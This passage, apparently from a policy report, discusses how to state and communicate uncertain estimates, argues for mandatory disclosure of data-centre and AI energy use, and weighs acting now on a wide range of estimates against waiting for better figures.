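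An estimate's review date should depend on how fast its inputs change. A figure for energy per query can be out of date within months, while one for the lifetime of a building may stay accurate for years. Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projecting data-centre energy use more than five years ahead.

An estimate can be scored only if the analyst says in advance what result would count as a miss. The claim that "AI could use as much electricity as a small country" is too vague to score, but a 90% interval for AI's electricity use in a named year and within a stated boundary can be checked against the metered total.

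### How readers respond to ranges

Officials sometimes leave out ranges for fear that people will stop trusting the number. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants, including readers of the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of figures. The experiments used ranges for facts such as unemployment, so they may not show how people would react to a range whose top is 16 times its bottom.

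Giving a probability only in words also loses information. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) found that people in 24 countries took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that the size of the consequences can also affect how readers interpret such terms. They add that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest stating the risk both ways.

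An estimate can lose its range long before it reaches the public. The National Audit Office reports that British departments typically send the Treasury a best estimate without a range, so the Treasury must request one case by case. Journalists also shorten what they receive, as they did with the estimate of 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query.

People who quote an estimate usually copy one sentence, so that sentence has to include the estimate's limits. "Data centres used 300 to 380 terawatt-hours in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency mining" is harder to quote without its range and scope than "Data centres used 340 terawatt-hours" followed by a paragraph of caveats. A conditional estimate should start with its condition, as in "If every employer adopted AI within ten years, productivity growth would rise by...". Stating what the estimate implies for the decision also helps readers who don't need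 the number. In the reporting example, "the duty pays for itself at any plausible number of incidents" is more useful to a legislator than "5,000 to 80,000".

### The case for mandatory disclosure

For electricity and computing power, the companies already hold many of the figures that outsiders try to estimate. An operator can read its total electricity use from a meter, while an outsider has to combine uncertain figures for shipments, prices, power ratings and utilisation. Amazon's disclosure that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips replaced an estimated range of 1.3 to 2.7 million with almost no effort.

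Companies have been voluntarily disclosing less about the energy use and emissions of their AI models. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released from 2010 to early 2025. Direct reporting of energy use or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and by early 2025 most new models came with no usable information. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, 84% of the text processed in May 2025 went through models without usable information. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical AI users, but the largest consumer chatbots also disclosed little at that time. Luccioni and colleagues add that withholding this information can hurt the companies, because exaggerated estimates damage their reputation.

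Existing duties cover part of the gap:

- **Data-centre energy in the EU.** Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use every year. The public sees only totals for countries and for the EU, which don't separate AI from other computing.
- **Training compute in the EU.** Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document the computing power and the known or estimated energy use of their models. They give this to regulators on request and don't have to publish it. Many open-source models are exempt.
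- **The United States.** An executive order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The federal survey of data-centre energy proposed in November 2026 has not begun.

Reporting energy use costs little, although companies object to the expense. If each of the 1,400 data centres in the proposed American survey spent 40 hours on the form at $100 an hour, the total would be $5.6 million a year. That is less than 1% of the price of a one-gigawatt gas power station, which a planner might build unnecessarily because of a bad forecast. A size threshold, such as the EU's 500 kilowatts, exempts the smallest operators.

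Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection. A rival could use a company's electricity consumption and chip count to work out its costs or guess when it will release a new model. Companies could instead report in confidence to a statistical agency that publishes only totals, perhaps after a delay. This works poorly where two companies run most of a region's data centres, because each could subtract its own consumption from the total and learn the other's. The agency would have to withhold that region's figure, which the local grid planner may need most.

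Security concerns apply mainly to details of individual sites. A public list of locations, power supplies and chip counts could help a saboteur or a foreign government. Large data centres are visible from space, so keeping their locations secret protects little, but their backup systems and the models they run are easier to hide. National totals reveal much less and are enough for most of the estimates discussed here.

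A disclosure rule also has to define what companies report. A form for reporting energy use that doesn't specify whether to include cooling, leased space or idle machines would produce totals as confusing as those from the "Generative AI" checkbox on the child-abuse tipline's form.

### Acting on a wide range or waiting

Waiting for better numbers also has a cost. In the reporting example with 500 to 8,000 incidents, suppose the government can either adopt the duty now or spend a year on a study first. If a year of reports would reveal the number of incidents as well as the study would, and the government could repeal the duty freely, adopting it now is better. The expected gain in the first year is $4.3 million if the government adopts the duty now and nothing if it waits. From the second year on, the two options are equal. Adopting the duty now also saves the cost of the study.

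The answer changes if acting is hard to undo. Suppose the duty also requires $20 million of new software and staff training at the start. The study has a 50% chance of showing that the duty isn't worth having, so waiting saves about $10 million on average, more than the $4.3 million it gives up. Waiting is then better if the study costs less than the difference, about $5.7 million. The case for acting first is also weaker if the reports would miss most incidents, as the first reports under a new law may, because the government would learn less from them.

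Many decisions can be split so that only one part depends on the disputed number. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend looking for information that supports decisions across a wide range of futures. Projections for US data centres in 2030 run from about 390 to 843 terawatt-hours, but even the lowest is twice the 192 estimated for 2024. Planners can therefore start on the connections and power lines needed for a doubling, and secure land and permits for further growth without ordering the equipment yet. Even the doubling could be wrong, since forecasters can share a mistake, as those who relied on internet traffic did, but building in stages would limit the loss.
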